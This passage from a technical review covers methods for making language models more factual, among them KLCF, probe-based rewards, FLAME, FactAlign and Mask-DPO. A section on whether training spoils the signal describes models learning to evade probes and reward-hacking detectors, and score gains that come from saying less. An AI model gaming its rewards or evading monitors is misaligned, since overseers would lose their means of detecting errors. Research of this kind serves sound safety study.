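Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use outside evidence more openly. Their method, KLCF, trains a model to express more of what it learned in pretraining. Before this training, the base model, which has only been pretrained, answers each prompt eight times, and a checker compares the claims in its answers with Wikipedia. After duplicates and unimportant claims are removed, the supported claims form a checklist of about eleven facts per prompt. A copy of the base model is also trained on supported and refuted claims to judge truth without looking anything up.

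The reward during GRPO has three main parts:

- **Recall:** the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly.
- **Precision:** among the checklist facts that the answer addresses, the share it gets right.
- **Truthfulness:** the judge's average score for all claims in the answer.

The base model could evidently already separate many of its true claims from its false ones. With only a few examples in its prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 judged 81% of claims correctly on a balanced test, and training raised this to 83%. The judge's training data excluded claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, so, unlike a checker with only two labels, the judge didn't learn to treat undocumented claims as false.

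KLCF raised this model's FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%, while GRPO with FActScore as the reward reached 54.8%. On LongFact, a set of open questions on many subjects, precision rose only from 0.685 to 0.704, but recall (with $K = 64$) rose from 0.614 to 0.776. The FActScore result is probably somewhat inflated, because the evaluation used the same judging model and copy of Wikipedia that were used to label the training claims.

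Rewarding truthfulness alone gave a FActScore of 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia topics, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Rewarding the checklist alone slightly raised recall and slightly lowered precision. Plain self-evaluation, a baseline tested by Li and colleagues, raised FActScore to 52.0% but cut recall on LongFact from 0.614 to 0.232. As with factual precision, a model can raise such a score most easily by saying less.

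Computing KLCF's reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. KLCF also needed about 20 hours of preparation, but later runs can reuse the results. The model learns nothing new, however, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the base model's knowledge as the standard could reinforce its mistakes. Checking against Wikipedia removes some of these mistakes, but it can't add a correct fact that the base model never produced in its eight attempts.

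### Reading the model's internal activity

A model may also have information about a claim that it doesn't express when asked. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for this information with probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about 5 million claims from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, then trained probes on Gemma's internal activity to predict the resulting labels.

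The reward applies to corrections rather than to whole answers. One pair of probes finds claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. In a separate context, the model must maintain, correct or retract each flagged claim, and two more probes score how well a correction or retraction deals with the error. Gemma itself also checks that the text is readable and specific.

The paper's reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model with the probes still running. The probes flag errors as the model writes, the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged error, and the system inserts the best one into the answer. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the effect of these insertions on the text that followed and 13 from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the model making fewer errors unaided, though it still made about 63 claims per answer, as it had before training.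 The untrained model, with the same probes and one draft per flagged claim, had about 31% fewer hallucinations.

Training also made the model less likely to maintain true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, of which there was about one per answer on average. The untrained model maintained such claims in 29% to 44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward gave nothing for maintaining a claim, even a true one. The 58% figure counts these needless withdrawals as new errors.

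Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for 300 training steps costs $3,818 with the probes and at least $344,064 with Gemini and web search. The comparison leaves out the cost of the 5 million web-checked labels. Still, the probes clearly picked up something that the model's written judgements missed. When Gemma graded the same candidate corrections in words, the top-rated of 256 succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often than with the probes. An earlier version of the project used such written grades as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more.

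### Does training spoil the signal?

When a reward is based on a model's internal activity, training might change that activity instead of the behaviour, so that the probe detects fewer errors while the text contains as many as before. Web search doesn't have this weakness. Prasad and colleagues guarded against the problem by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Changes inside the trained model therefore can't raise the reward unless they also change the text.

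Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activity. Using the probes to choose the best of 32 drafts successfully corrected or retracted about 55% of the correctly flagged errors, whether the probes ran on the trained model or the frozen copy. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked drafts usefully after 360 training steps, though the researchers caution that longer training might change the result.

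*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model against probes, including one that detects reward hacking. If the probe's score serves only as a reward, training changes which texts the model tends to write. If gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) also pass through the probe, training can lower the score of a given text by changing how the model represents it. Passing gradients through the probe suppressed the reward hacking but left the original probe much worse at detecting it. Without those gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

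Keeping a probe's gradients out of training may not always stop a model from learning to evade the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a penalty applied only through the reward could still teach a model to shift its internal activity away from a probe. Earlier work reviewed in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that preference training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup.

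The information often remains in the model even when the original probe stops working. Fel and colleagues could recover it in most settings by fitting a new probe to the trained model, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar finding for GRPO. But fitting a new probe requires new labels, and for factuality those have to come from checking claims against outside evidence again.

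## How does FLAME make fine-tuning and preference training more factual?

FLAME (short for factuality-aware alignment) extends factuality training from FactTune's narrow subjects to a general chat model, which must also explain games and tell stories. Lin and colleagues based the method on a small pilot, in which a model became more accurate when trained on its own answers but less accurate when trained on better ones.

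### A pilot with biographies

The pilot used Llama-2 7B, a small open model Meta released in 2023, to generate biographies, with 500 subjects for training and 183 others for testing. The pretrained model wrote ten biographies of each training subject in two ways. In one, the prompt contained only a few example biographies to show the format (a few-shot prompt). In the other, it also contained ten Wikipedia passages. On the test subjects, adding the passages raised FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4.

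Lin and colleagues then used these biographies as training data. All the trained models had to answer the test questions from memory:

| Model | FActScore | Correct / wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on answers with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
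| DPO on answers from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers with passages to answers from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The SFT comparison is weak evidence at best, because the gap is 2.2 points on 183 people and the paper gives no error bars. The DPO gap of 18 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues think the passages probably introduced facts the model didn't know, and that training on them encouraged it to guess, much as Schulman had conjectured about SFT. The DPO result fits this account. After DPO, the model gave about 48 facts per biography, up from about 37 after SFT on the same kind of answers, but slightly fewer were correct.

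The DPO result may also have been worse because the two answers in each pair came from different sources. The preferred answer always came from the model with passages and the rejected one from the model without them, so DPO could lower its loss by learning any difference between the two sources, such as a more encyclopaedic style. When both answers come from memory, they have much the same style and differ mainly in their facts. Training on the mixed pairs also lowered the relative probability of the text that the model writes when it relies on what it knows. The pilot didn't measure which facts were new to the model, so it can't separate these effects.

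Later experiments support the explanation for SFT more directly. For example, Kaplan and colleagues did not see the loss of accuracy they had measured when they left the new facts out of the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a 2025 finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. There is less evidence on DPO. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that preference training might have similar effects, but left the question to future work.

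The best of the pilot's trained models scored 41.6, well below the 55.4 that the untrained model reached with passages in its prompt. Letting a system search when it answers would probably help more than either kind of training did here.

### Replacing some of the human answers

Lin and colleagues apply the full method to the much larger Llama-2 70B and compare it with a standard alignment procedure. The standard procedure begins with SFT on 3,200 instructions, each paired with its best human-written answer, from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The SFT data also include 1,630 examples of scoring answers, so that the model can later score its own. DPO then trains the model on pairs of its own answers, which it has scored for how well they follow the instruction.

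FLAME changes both fine-tuning and preference training, but only for instructions that seek facts. It identifies these by prompting the fine-tuned baseline model to judge whether answering an instruction requires "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 instructions as fact-seeking, including "Please give me a brief history of coffee" but not the request for a story about a pig. The sorting is rough, since a request to solve a cubic equation also counts as fact-seeking, although Wikipedia passages are of little use for checking the algebra.

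For the 1,013 fact-seeking instructions, FLAME replaces the human answers with answers from the pretrained model. For each one, it retrieves the five most similar instructions in the collection and includes them in the prompt, with their human answers, as examples. The model then writes ten answers, and FLAME uses all of them as SFT targets. The other 2,187 instructions keep their human answers.

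FLAME doesn't select the ten answers for accuracy, so the model trains on its own mistakes as well as its knowledge. This stage is meant only to avoid introducing new facts. FLAME doesn't favour true statements over false ones until the DPO stage.

### Ranking the same answers twice

For DPO, FLAME uses another 20,000 instructions from Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat version of the model. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each instruction, then scores each answer three times from 1 to 5 for instruction following. FLAME averages the scores and combines the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers into an instruction-following pair.

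If the instruction seeks facts, a claim checker also computes each answer's factual precision, and the most and least precise answers form a factuality pair. Suppose that four answers about the history of coffee receive these scores:

| Answer | Instruction following | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| C | 3.7 | 0.50 |
| D | 2.7 | 0.75 |

In the instruction-following pair, A is preferred to D, even though D is more accurate. In the factuality pair, B is preferred to C. FLAME drops a factuality pair if its instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5, but these differ by 0.3, so it keeps the pair. If D had been the most precise answer, the pair would have been D over C, with a difference of 1.0, and FLAME would have dropped it. With that pair, DPO would have trained the model to prefer a clearly less helpful answer.

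This procedure produced 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs. Training draws equally from the two sets for 500 steps of 64 pairs, so each factuality pair is used about four times and most instruction-following pairs about once. SFT takes roughly one hour and DPO roughly four on 64 A100 GPUs.

The claim checker is fairly crude. One 7-billion-parameter model splits the answer into facts, and another labels each fact true or false after reading ten Wikipedia passages. The search uses the instruction as its query rather than each fact, which takes little compute but may well leave facts on side topics without evidence.

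Lin and colleagues tested the checker by comparing its ranking of answers by number of errors with human annotations. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.34. Ignoring ties, the checker ordered about two out of three pairs of answers as the annotators did. Checking whole sentences instead of single facts lowered the correlation to 0.25, and using the fine-tuned 70B model as the judge gave 0.31. Taking the most and least precise of four answers presumably helps, because a large gap between them is less likely to come from the checker's mistakes.

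### Results on Llama-2 70B

These results date from 2024, and newer models have since superseded Llama-2. Lin and colleagues measured factual precision on the 183 biographies and two broader sets, Alpaca Fact (241 fact-seeking instructions) and FAVA (141 knowledge-intensive ones). They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares two models' answers to 805 instructions. A win rate of 50% means a model does as well as the one trained with standard alignment.

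| Training | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: correct / wrong | Alpaca Fact: FActScore | FAVA: FActScore | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (few-shot prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT, standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, factuality pairs only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
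| Standard SFT, FLAME's DPO | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
| FLAME's SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 66.2% |

Full FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for standard alignment, and won 51.2% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. On average, its biographies contained slightly more correct facts and 6.5 fewer wrong ones. The pattern was the same on the other two sets. On Alpaca Fact, for example, correct facts per answer rose from 22.9 to 24.1 and wrong ones fell from 34.6 to 25.5. The total number of facts fell on all three sets, but the higher precision didn't come only from writing less, because the number of correct facts rose.

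Llama-2-Chat beat the standard model in about two thirds of the AlpacaEval comparisons, which measure helpfulness, but its biographies contained almost twice as many wrong facts as correct ones. Meta trained it on proprietary data, so it's unclear from this comparison which part of its training was responsible. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether FLAME would avoid a trade-off between helpfulness and accuracy in alignment on that scale.

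FLAME also didn't restore the accuracy the model had before alignment. With a few examples in its prompt, the pretrained model scored 53.1 on biographies, higher than any of the trained versions. But it wrote only about 29 facts per biography, while the FLAME model wrote about 54, more than half of them wrong.

There is little sign that FLAME added knowledge. The model trained with it scored 69.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 69.3% for standard alignment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3%. Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA were also nearly the same.

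The biography scores should be read with some caution. The researchers left out FActScore's usual penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts because they expected AlpacaEval to detect answers with too little information. The reward and the test also rely on Wikipedia, so they probably share some mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70B models in 2026, the biography gain was 2.6 points rather than 5.6, and the win rate was only 37.7%.

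### What each stage contributes

Comparing the eight trained versions separates the effects of the two stages. Starting from standard alignment, changing only the SFT stage raised the biography score by 4.0 points, and changing only the DPO stage raised it by 2.6. Changing both raised it by 5.6, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

On the broader sets, the DPO change helped more than the SFT change. On Alpaca Fact, the SFT change alone added 2.3 points, the DPO change alone added 3.4, and the two together added 7.1. On FAVA, the gains were 2.1, 3.5 and 6.0. The DPO change may have helped more because FLAME's SFT stage changes the answers to only about a thousand instructions, while its DPO stage uses a much larger and more varied set.

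FLAME's DPO stage lowered precision on biographies from 49.5 after SFT to 47.9. Standard DPO from the same starting point lowered it further, to 46.3, so the factuality pairs only reduced the loss in precision from preference training. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, FLAME's DPO raised precision above the SFT level by 7.3 and 4.7 points. It also accounts for nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, since the model won only 29.1% of comparisons after SFT alone.

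Why the SFT change helps is less clear than the pilot might suggest. Standard SFT lowered the biography score from 53.1 to 44.7, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts in the human answers. But the training makes only about three passes through the data, and Gekhman and colleagues found that their model had absorbed few new facts after five to ten. (Theirs was a different model with different training settings, and larger models may learn new facts faster.)

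FLAME's SFT may also improve accuracy partly because the model learns from its own answers to write less. After training on human answers, it wrote about 48 facts per biography instead of 29, while with FLAME's SFT it wrote about 39. A longer biography has to include details that the model knows less well.

Lin and colleagues also tried training the model only on its own answers, without the human ones. It scored 48.5 on biographies, no better than FLAME's mixture, and its win rate against standard SFT was 48.1%, compared with 51.2% for the mixture. Human answers evidently still help with instructions that don't seek facts. Training DPO on factuality pairs alone gave good precision but reduced the win rate to 40.8%. Lin and colleagues expect FactTune to have the same drawback because it too optimises only for accuracy.

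Kaplan and colleagues later found another way to limit the harm from SFT. They kept the original answers but updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. On ordinary instruction data, accuracy on known facts fell by 0.9 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under normal SFT. The model was somewhat less helpful, scoring 47.2% on AlpacaEval rather than 50.5%. The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have compared this approach directly with FLAME's.

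### Changing parts of the recipe

Lin and colleagues tested several variants of FLAME. The DPO variants all start from the standard SFT model, so their baseline is that model's biography score of about 45 and win rate of 51.7%.

FLAME also reports results for both training stages without sorting the instructions. In the SFT stage, the model trained on equal amounts of human answers and its own answers for every instruction. The biography score fell from 49.5 to 48.4, and the win rate against standard SFT fell from 51.2% to 47.6%. In the DPO stage, using factuality pairs for every instruction raised the biography score to 46.8 but lowered the win rate to 46.8%. The loss of helpfulness makes sense, because if the checker ranks four stories about a pig on the moon by how much of each one Wikipedia supports, the best story won't necessarily rank first.

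The checker would try to verify even a sentence like "Of course." at the start of an answer about the Commodore 64 computer. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model decide which sentences contained factual knowledge, and computed precision from those alone. With this change, the biography score fell to 42.9 and the number of wrong facts rose from 30.3 to 36.8, about as many as with standard DPO.

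The filter's mistakes probably explain this. It correctly skipped "Of course.", but it also skipped a statement that the Commodore 128 succeeded the Commodore 64 and another about the skirmishes that led to the American Revolutionary War. A false claim in such a sentence would not have counted against the answer. Lin and colleagues still think a more accurate filter could help. VeriScore makes a similar selection by extracting only verifiable claims.

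FLAME makes its factuality pairs from only the most and least precise of the four answers. Using every pair of answers whose precision differed by at least 0.2 increased the number of factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126, but the biography score stayed at 45.0 and the win rate fell slightly, to 50.7%.

Lin and colleagues also tried a single combined score, which multiplied factual precision by five and added the instruction-following score. They formed each pair from the answers with the highest and lowest totals. In the coffee example, B would total 8.0 and C 6.2, so B would again be preferred to C. The biography score was 45.1 and the win rate 50.1%, nearly the same as with separate rankings.

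This last result weakens one of the paper's arguments. Lin and colleagues had blamed the inaccuracy of standard alignment partly on its use of a single score for all of an answer's qualities together, but a single score seems to work about as well as two if it includes accuracy. They note that such a score could also serve as the reward for PPO. The test was probably incomplete, however, because the combined score seems to have replaced only the factuality pairs, leaving the ordinary instruction-following pairs in the training data.

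### Length and obscure people

Standard DPO made answers much longer than standard SFT did, by an average of 64% on AlpacaEval. Adding the factuality pairs barely changed the length of AlpacaEval answers, but shortened the biographies by 7%, the Alpaca Fact answers by 4% and the FAVA answers by 8%. The factuality pairs therefore mostly affected answers to the kind of question they came from.

With the added pairs, the model's biographies contained on average 4.7 fewer wrong facts and 0.9 fewer correct ones. Cutting facts at random would have removed about two correct facts for every three wrong ones, the ratio in which they occurred, so the model was evidently better than chance at leaving out facts it was likely to get wrong.

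Two of the paper's examples suggest that FLAME mainly shortens answers about little-known subjects. Asked about Ji Sung, a well-known South Korean actor, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known American actress, the standard model produced a numbered list of ten items with many errors, including two named husbands and the years of a marriage and a divorce. The FLAME model wrote a shorter biography and said only that she had married twice, which left fewer facts for the checker to reject. Its biography was still unreliable, as it dated the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early.

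Lin and colleagues conclude from such cases that FLAME reduces errors about obscure subjects by giving less detail. They don't break down the scores by how well known the subjects are, so the size of this effect is unknown.

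## Should the reward judge the whole answer or each sentence?

FactTune and FLAME give a whole answer one score, so training treats its true and false sentences alike. Working out which parts of an answer earned its score is called credit assignment. FactAlign and several later methods address this problem by scoring sentences separately. In experiments that isolate this change, sentence scores usually add a few points, but they work best alongside a score for the whole answer.

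### One score for ten claims

Suppose that the biography of Inger Holm scores better than the model's other attempts:

| Sentence | Supported claims | Effect of one score for the answer | Effect of separate sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nationality, profession, birth year | 3 of 3 | More likely | More likely |
| 2. Studies, herbarium, wrong date as director | 2 of 3 | More likely | Less likely |
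| 3. Mosses, guide to Greenland's plants | 2 of 2 | More likely | More likely |
| 4. Invented medal, evening classes | 0 of 2 | More likely | Less likely |

If the biography scores worse than the others, a single score makes all four sentences less likely, including the one with Holm's correct birth year. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls this the central limitation of methods such as GRPO, which give every token of an answer the same advantage. *AnchorCredit* (2026) identifies a similar conflict in answers whose parts have separate rewards, because the shared advantage can oppose a part's own score.

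*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO has the same weakness. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so DPO pushes up the probability of every sentence in the preferred answer and pushes down the probability of every sentence in the rejected one.

A model can still learn from a single score which claims to avoid, because over many samples the invented medal will appear more often in low-scoring answers than in high-scoring ones. But the signal is weak in long answers. Suppose each claim has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others. In an answer with 10 claims, whether the medal claim is supported changes precision by 0.10, while chance variation in the other nine has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 100 claims, the figures are 0.01 and 0.046, so training needs many more samples to detect the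 effect of one claim.

### How FactAlign trains on both levels

*FactAlign* (2024), by Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen of National Taiwan University, builds on KTO, which is easy to apply to sentences because it needs no preference pairs. DPO would need a better and a worse sentence following the same text.

Let $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. The KTO loss for that answer is

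$$\ell = \begin{cases} \lambda_c\,[\,1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\,] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_r\,[\,1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\,] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved overall from its starting version, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ set how much good and bad examples count. Once a good answer is far above the baseline, raising it further barely lowers the loss.

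The sentence-level extension, fKTO, applies the same formula to each sentence $s_i$, treating the prompt and all earlier sentences as the context. It averages the result over the $n$ sentences of the answer, and FactAlign adds this to the answer-level loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}$$

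FactAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1 for answers and 0.5 for sentences. Huang and Chen think sentences need the higher value because the log-probability of one sentence changes less than that of a whole answer.

An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good if the checker supports every claim in it. (The printed rule requires the share of supported claims to exceed 1.0, which is impossible, but the text makes the intention clear.) By the sentence rule, the first and third sentences about Holm are good and the other two are bad.

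The biography as a whole has an F1@100 of only 0.13, far too low to be labelled good. Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to earn that label, and one with 80% precision needs about 89. The answer label therefore depends heavily on length, so the sentence labels have to provide much of the incentive to avoid errors. Favouring longer answers is partly justified because FactAlign's prompts ask for as many specific details as possible.

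Training runs for three rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo writes 30 new questions on each of 38 topics, the current model answers them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo checks the claims against Wikipedia. The model then trains on these answers together with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This procedure is a compromise between offline and online training. Huang and Chen got worse results when they trained on the same data for more than one pass, so the fresh answers matter.

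### A discrepancy in the recall formula

The printed definition of F1@100 is probably a slip. Like VeriFastScore's formula, it calculates recall from all claims, as $\min(1, T/100)$, whereas SAFE counts only the supported ones. For answers with up to 100 claims, the printed version works out as

$$F = \frac{2ST}{100\,S + T^2}$$

With $S$ fixed, this score rises as the model adds unsupported claims, until $T$ reaches $\sqrt{100\,S}$. Holm's biography would score 0.18 as it stands and 0.26 with 16 more false claims. Under SAFE's formula, those 16 claims would lower the score from 0.13 to 0.11.

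The published results fit SAFE's formula. Before factuality training, Google's small Gemma-2B model averaged 66.8 claims per answer with a precision of 77.4%. With those averages, F1@100 would be about 62.0 under SAFE's formula and 71.7 under the printed one, and the paper reports 61.7. For Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, the two estimates are 66.8 and 77.8, and the reported figure is 66.9. The *FactAlign* code documentation also describes generating the training data with an adapted version of SAFE. So the training labels probably did not favour invented claims.

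### Longer answers or more accurate ones?

These results are from 2024. Huang and Chen measured F1@100 and precision on LongFact, and helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10:

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
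| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's improvement of almost 25 points came nearly entirely from writing more. If it had doubled its claims without becoming any more precise, its F1@100 would have been about 87. Unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to 28.

Llama-3's results are better evidence for the method. The model already wrote nearly enough supported claims for full recall, so most of its smaller gain came from precision, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer. Its FActScore on biographies rose by 7.9 points, compared with 2.8 for Gemma.

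Gemma's large MT-Bench gain probably came more from UltraFeedback than from the factuality labels. Gemma had received only SFT, while the other two models had already received their developers' alignment training, and those models' scores barely changed.

In one of the paper's own examples, the checker appears to have accepted an invented claim. Asked about the Hague Conventions, the trained Gemma model listed a 1998 convention on the "Rights of Visigothic Migrants", which does not exist. The paper reports 65 claims and an F1@100 of 78.9 for this answer. That is about the highest score possible with 65 claims, so the checker must have accepted practically all of them.

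### What the sentence labels add

Huang and Chen tested the parts of the method on Gemma, using one round of training for each variant:

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| FactAlign, one round | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| Without sentence labels | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Without UltraFeedback | 61.3 | 65.7% |
| Without factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| FactAlign, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6% |

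Removing the sentence labels lowered F1@100 by 4.0 points. With answer labels alone, precision fell below its level after SFT, and adding the sentence labels raised it above that level. We would expect this if the answer label mainly rewards length and the sentence labels mainly discourage errors.

The evidence is fairly limited. Changing the answer threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 or 0.85 lowered the score by about 3 points, and changing the sentence-level $\beta$ lowered it by between 1 and 2. The paper gives no error bars, so a 4-point difference between two training runs could partly be luck.

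Without UltraFeedback, the model overfitted and often repeated itself. A 2026 retraining by Amatya and colleagues also left out the general data and likewise did not improve F1@100.

To test whether the training carries over to new topics, Huang and Chen trained with factuality data from 19 topics and tested on the other 19. On the unseen topics, F1@100 was 72.2, compared with 68.2 for a model trained only on general data. On the topics used for training, it was 76.5 compared with 69.5. The gain on unseen topics was therefore a little over half the gain on the training topics.

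Variety in the training questions seems to help with this. Gu and colleagues, who also tested on topics absent from the training data, cut their training data to a third in two ways. Keeping all 2,682 topics with one question each gave a score of 69.0%, while keeping 894 topics with three questions each gave 65.0%.

### Other ways to give credit to parts of an answer

The idea of rewarding parts of an answer separately is older than FactAlign. Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023) trained reward models on human feedback about segments of answers. Later factuality methods mostly take their labels from automatic checkers.

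Mask-DPO keeps DPO's pairs but removes the sentences that would teach the wrong lesson. A model called ANAH-v2 first labels each sentence of several answers as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one. The loss then includes only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the hallucinated sentences of the rejected one:

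$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in } y_w} \log\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in } y_l} \log\frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j)}\right)$$

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding sentences. If Holm's biography were the preferred answer, Mask-DPO would make the first and third sentences, which are true, more likely and ignore the other two. If it were the rejected answer, Mask-DPO would make the second and fourth sentences less likely and ignore the true ones.

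Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the mask on pairs chosen by the same annotator. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled correct was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. Because ANAH-v2 had also supplied the training labels, the team measured FActScore too, which rose from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and 25.6% with the mask. On both measures, ordinary DPO, which uses one label per answer, produced about two thirds of the total improvement, and the mask added the rest.

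The mask does not compensate for badly chosen pairs. When the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones from memory, the ANAH-v2 score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's score. FLAME's pilot had failed in a similar way with ordinary DPO.

Other work applies sentence rewards to models that write out their reasoning before a final answer. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) shows that it also doesn't help a model that confidently repeats the same wrong answer, because every attempt earns a reward of zero.

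Their method, FSPO, compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence earns +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores, plus a point for a correct final answer, gives the answer's total reward and hence its GRPO advantage $A$. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence:

- **Supported:** $|A|$, even if the answer as a whole did badly.
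- **Contradicted:** $-|A|$, even if the answer as a whole did well.
- **Neither:** $A$, as in ordinary GRPO.

Each sentence determines the direction of its update, but the size depends on how far the whole answer's reward is from the group average. A false statement in an answer near that average therefore receives almost no penalty.

After FSPO training, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Training also included 8,000 mathematics problems, so comparing the model with its untrained version cannot isolate the effect of the sentence rewards. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with GRPO using the same total reward but no adjustment for individual sentences. They report the results only as training curves, where FSPO stays ahead on both mathematics and a test of recognising hallucinated answers.

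*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checker with a signal that takes much less compute. Its method, CorVer, extracts a subject and an object from each sentence and counts how often the two occur near each other in Wikipedia. The reward is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, and +0.1 for 20 or more. Every token also receives a reward for the correctness of the final answer and one for its format.

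The counts don't measure how the subject and object are related. A false claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris would probably earn the bonus, because her name and "Paris" often occur together. Even so, CorVer had higher average accuracy than the team's own runs of FSPO on all four models compared. On two of them, CorVer's training took under two hours on average, compared with ten for FSPO.

Fan and colleagues also tested how much the counts helped on their own and how much more they helped when applied to each sentence. On Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy over five sets of short factual questions was 32.6% without the counts, 35.5% with the counts averaged over the whole answer, and 37.7% with a separate reward for each sentence. Accuracy improved at both steps on every set. The reasoning became only slightly more factual, with precision rising from 83.7% in the untrained model to 85.0%.

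| Method | What gets its own credit | Source of the labels | Measured benefit of finer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAlign | Sentences, plus the whole answer | Claims checked against Wikipedia | F1@100: 73.1 → 77.1 |
| Mask-DPO | Sentences within a preference pair | A trained sentence annotator | FActScore: 23.4% → 25.6% |
| FSPO | Sentences of the reasoning | Comparison with supplied passages | Better training curves |
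| CorVer | Sentences of the reasoning and answer | Word counts in Wikipedia | Accuracy: 35.5% → 37.7% |

### The case against sentence rewards

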